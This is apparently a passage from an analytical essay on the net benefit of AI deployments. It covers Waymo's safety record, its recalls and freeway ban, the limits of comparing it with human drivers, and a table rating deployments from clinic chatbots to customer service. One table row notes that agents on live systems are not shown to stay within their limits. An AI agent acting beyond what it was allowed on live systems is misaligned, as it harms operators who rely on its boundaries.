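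The human baseline also leaves out freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in those incidents. Waymo issued one recall for this problem and another because cars misread police hand signals at intersections. The recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The errors were correlated because every car had the same faults.

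Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show whether they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over the same distance, so a lower count could be due to chance. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard, because driverless cars still cause many of the problems that other cars do. It adds that driverless cars block bike lanes and emergency vehicles and spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Public transport is much safer than any car, so a passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus may be no safer in a driverless car and adds to the traffic.

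That last objection, about what Waymo's rides are compared with, is a good one. Waymo's record shows a large benefit where its rides replace human driving, but the overall benefit depends on how many rides do so, which crash statistics can't measure.

### Why the evidence on driving is stronger

Driving is relatively easy to judge, for three reasons. The task has clear limits, so when the cars failed on freeways, regulators could stop freeway driving and leave the rest in place. The harm is easy to count, because an injury crash leaves a damaged car and usually a record. And people have driven the same streets for decades, so the cars can be compared with human drivers.

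It also helped that US regulators require companies to report crashes, so Waymo can't simply leave out the bad ones. But regulators don't require companies to report mileage, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crash rates can therefore be studied only for operators that publish it. Waymo's figures don't show how safe its competitors are.

Health chatbots lack nearly all of this. One chatbot answers questions on everything from rashes to chemotherapy, and when a patient who consulted it stays at home too long, no record mentions the chatbot. Few people have measured how well patients decide without one. An operator could change some of this by defining a narrower task, such as deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance, and comparing the chatbot's advice with patients' later hospital records, with their consent.

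On city streets, Waymo fully meets the conditions of reliability, high stakes and low oversight, but only partly meets the scale condition. It provides many rides, but in the IIHS study it drove only about 0.02% as far as people did in the same places. The table compares Waymo with the other deployments and includes a verdict on net benefit, all as of December 2026.

| Deployment | Reliable | At scale | High stakes | Low oversight | Net benefit |
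|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult in Kenyan clinics | Mostly | Within one network | In some visits | No | Better decisions; better health not shown |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Not shown | No | For some drugs | No | Not shown |
| Routine code changes | Yes, where companies track failures | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Likely at the heaviest users |
| Software libraries with machine-checked proofs | Yes, for what the proofs cover | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Depends on adoption |
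| Agents on live systems | Not shown to stay within limits | Growing | Yes | Varies | Likely for finding faults |
| Klarna's customer service | Probably | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Likely |
| Health questions to chatbots | Not shown with real users | Yes | For some questions | Yes | Not shown |
| New York City's business chatbot (closed) | No | Unclear | Moderate | Yes | None shown |
| Machine translation in hospitals and courts | Varies by language | Yes | Yes | Often | Likely only where no translator is available |
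| Waymo on city streets | Yes | Many rides, tiny share | Yes | Yes | Yes, where it replaces human drivers |
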